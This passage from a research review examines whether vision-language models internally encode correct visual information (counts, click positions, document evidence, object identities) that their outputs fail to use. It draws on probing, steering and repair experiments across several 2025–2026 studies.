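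The researchers then steered InternVL2-1B toward the correct count. For example, if the model answered 5 and the true count was 7, they pushed its internal vector from the probe's direction for 5 toward the direction for 7. Accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% on one set of pictures and by 6 to 8 points on two others, while random directions didn't help. The probe's directions clearly affect the output, but the researchers supplied the true count, and steering toward it could work even if the model hadn't encoded it. Steering toward a wrong number would show whether this happens.

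In their last experiment, a probe flags answers that are likely to be wrong. A new prompt then tells the model that its answer was definitely wrong and asks for the correct one, without revealing the count. The table gives the ranges over the four sets of generated pictures.

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Flagged errors corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 24–30 | 31–35 | 8–17 |
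| InternVL2-4B | 35–43 | 44–51 | 9–28 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61–72 | 62–73 | 4–15 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67–92 | 77–94 | 25–61 |

A model that picked one of the other eight counts at random would correct 12.5% of its errors, so InternVL2-1B and Qwen3-VL-2B did about as well as guessing. Qwen3-VL-8B did much better. Some of its corrections may come from switching to a neighbouring number, but it probably had usable information about the true count in many of the cases it got wrong.

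*DecoyCount* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,586 photographs with decoys that lead them to count wrongly. A cue about the intended way of counting raised accuracy by 12.1 to 22.1 points, and the gain was often larger for more capable models. The cue adds no detail to the picture, so poor vision can't explain the errors it removed. Some of the gain could come from a clearer question, although describing a realistic scenario without the cue didn't improve overall accuracy.

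### Clicks and written coordinates

In the 2025 workshop paper *Interpreting Vision Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Zheng and colleagues studied UI-TARS 1.5, an open model that operates computers by writing the coordinates of each click. They gave it 1,445 plain grey images, each with one coloured square filling exactly one patch, and told it to click on the square. It clicked on the correct patch in 413 images (28.6%), one patch too low in 837 and two patches too low in 76.

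In the middle layers, a probe recovered the true position with an average error below 10 pixels; an error of up to 14 pixels still falls inside the square. The probe for the position the model would click had an average error of 16 to 20 pixels. The model's confidence in the digits it wrote rose only in the last two layers, even when the digits were wrong.

Because most clicks were exactly one patch too low, a probe could find the square by reading the planned click and moving it up by 28 pixels. If every click landed at the centre of its patch, this shortcut would have an average vertical error of at least 9.5 pixels, close to the probe's error. But the probe recovered the planned click less accurately than the square, so it probably did not use the shortcut.

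This is one of the clearest cases for the readout view, because a bright square on a grey background is hard to miss and the errors are regular. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned from real screens that the place to click is often below the most noticeable feature. They didn't test this or try to correct the clicks.

A model can also find more in a document than its written coordinates show. *CiteVQA* (2026) requires models to answer questions about documents and mark the evidence with boxes. In one example, a large Qwen3-VL model answered correctly but drew boxes around blank or incomplete areas.

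In *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) had six open models quote the relevant text instead of writing boxes, and separate software found the quotation on the page. The models identified between 26% and 47% of the necessary evidence this way, compared with at most 8% with written boxes, and the quality of their answers changed little. The software's help accounts for some of the gain. The result fits the earlier finding that LLaVA-1.5's attention located objects far better than its written boxes did. A wrong box is therefore poor evidence that a model failed to find something.

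### The vision encoder compared with the whole model

Researchers can also probe the vision encoder, which runs before the language model. If the probe recovers the answer but the full model still answers wrongly, the information was lost or not used later.

*Encoded but Unused* cites *Hidden in Plain Sight*, by Stephanie Fu and colleagues (2025), as showing that information that is easy to recover from the encoder's intermediate layers may not affect the answer. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) cites research suggesting that some perceptual limits arise in the language model even when the encoder's vectors are adequate. But recovering information from an intermediate layer doesn't show that the language model received it, because the model may receive only the output of a late encoder layer, and the information could be lost before then.

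El-Shangiti and colleagues also found the true count in the encoders, often within the first ten layers. Averaging over all patches worked better than using the last patch, presumably because the objects were spread across the picture.

Their probes also seemed able to predict from the encoder alone whether the model would answer wrongly, but the researchers warn against trusting this result. Models make more errors on crowded pictures, so the probes could succeed just by recognizing crowded pictures. Any probe that predicts errors can have this problem if difficult questions look different from easy ones.

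### Failing to see and failing to know

Some questions about a picture need a fact that isn't in it, such as where a certain moth lives. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (*Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, 2026) used a series of tests to sort four open models' answers to such questions. First, the model had to confirm the correct name of the thing in the picture and reject three wrong names. If it passed but had answered the original question wrongly, the researchers asked the question again with the name included.

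| Outcome | What it means | Share, plants and animals (%) | Share, famous people, places, logos and paintings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | Fails the name test | 6–26 | 9–23 |
| Unrecallable fact | Answers correctly only when given the name | 13–21 | 14–21 |
| Unknown fact | Answers wrongly even when given the name | 51–64 | 37–38 |
| Success | Answers the original question correctly | At most 21 | At most 35 |

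In a fifth category, visual-evidence failure, the model recognized the object at first but not after the researchers degraded the picture. The researchers created these cases themselves, so they did not count them in the shares.

The unrecallable facts, a minority of the errors, fit the readout view best because the model recognized the object and could give the fact once it had the name. Most often, the model recognized the object but couldn't give the fact even with the name, and neither a sharper picture nor better use of the image would help. The name test may overstate recognition, though, since confirming a name is easier than producing it.

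Vo and colleagues trained probes to predict each outcome before the model answered. They scored the probes by average precision (PR-AUC), which depends on how common an outcome is, so each score has to be compared with the chance level for that outcome.

| Decision | Best average score | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model recognize the object? | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Was the picture degraded, or is the object unknown? | 97.0 | 31.4 |
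| Will it answer correctly, having recognized the object? | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Would the name be enough to get the fact? | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The second score is high partly because the researchers added blur, noise and compression to one of the two groups, which a probe could detect without measuring whether the object was still recognizable. The last score is barely above chance, so the probes hardly separate facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but fails to retrieve.

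The researchers also used the predictions to choose a remedy, which raised accuracy by 31 to 39 points. GPT-5 carried out the remedies, and the largest share of the gain usually came from cases where it supplied a missing fact. The improvement therefore shows that the predictions are useful, but it is little evidence of what the original model had perceived.

### Repairs as evidence, and the kinds of question

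Because a probe learns from labels that the model doesn't have when it answers, it may combine weak traces that the model has no way to combine. Repairing answers without supplying the solution is stronger evidence, because the model itself has to produce the right output. The repairs so far are modest:

| Intervention | Help that the researchers supplied | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
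| Steering toward altered colours | The direction from ordinary to altered pictures | 15–33% |
| More attention to the object | The object's location | 25% with evidence detected, 12% without |
| Telling the model that its count is wrong | A warning for answers that a probe flagged | 4–17% in the two smallest models, 9–61% in the other two |

When an intervention fails to correct an answer, the detail may still be encoded, since the intervention may have been too crude. But these results don't show that most errors would disappear if models used the information they already encode.

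The readout view is strongest for questions about the colour, material or shape of a clearly visible object, for small counts and for the position of a click. It is also the most natural explanation when a picture contradicts a strong expectation. But the relevant information in these cases is coarse. A single patch can show that a banana is blue, while reading "moma" requires telling similar letters apart within a few patches.

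For small print and tiny objects, the resolution view is still better supported. In the experiments by Ge and colleagues, enlarging the region corrected most of the selected errors, while repeating its existing image tokens corrected few. None of the probing experiments here tested whether the region's image tokens contained the letters of a misread word. Researchers could test this by training a probe on words that a model reads correctly, then applying it to words of the same size that the model attends to but misreads. If the probe recovered "moma" when the model answered "ama", the readout view would extend to small print.
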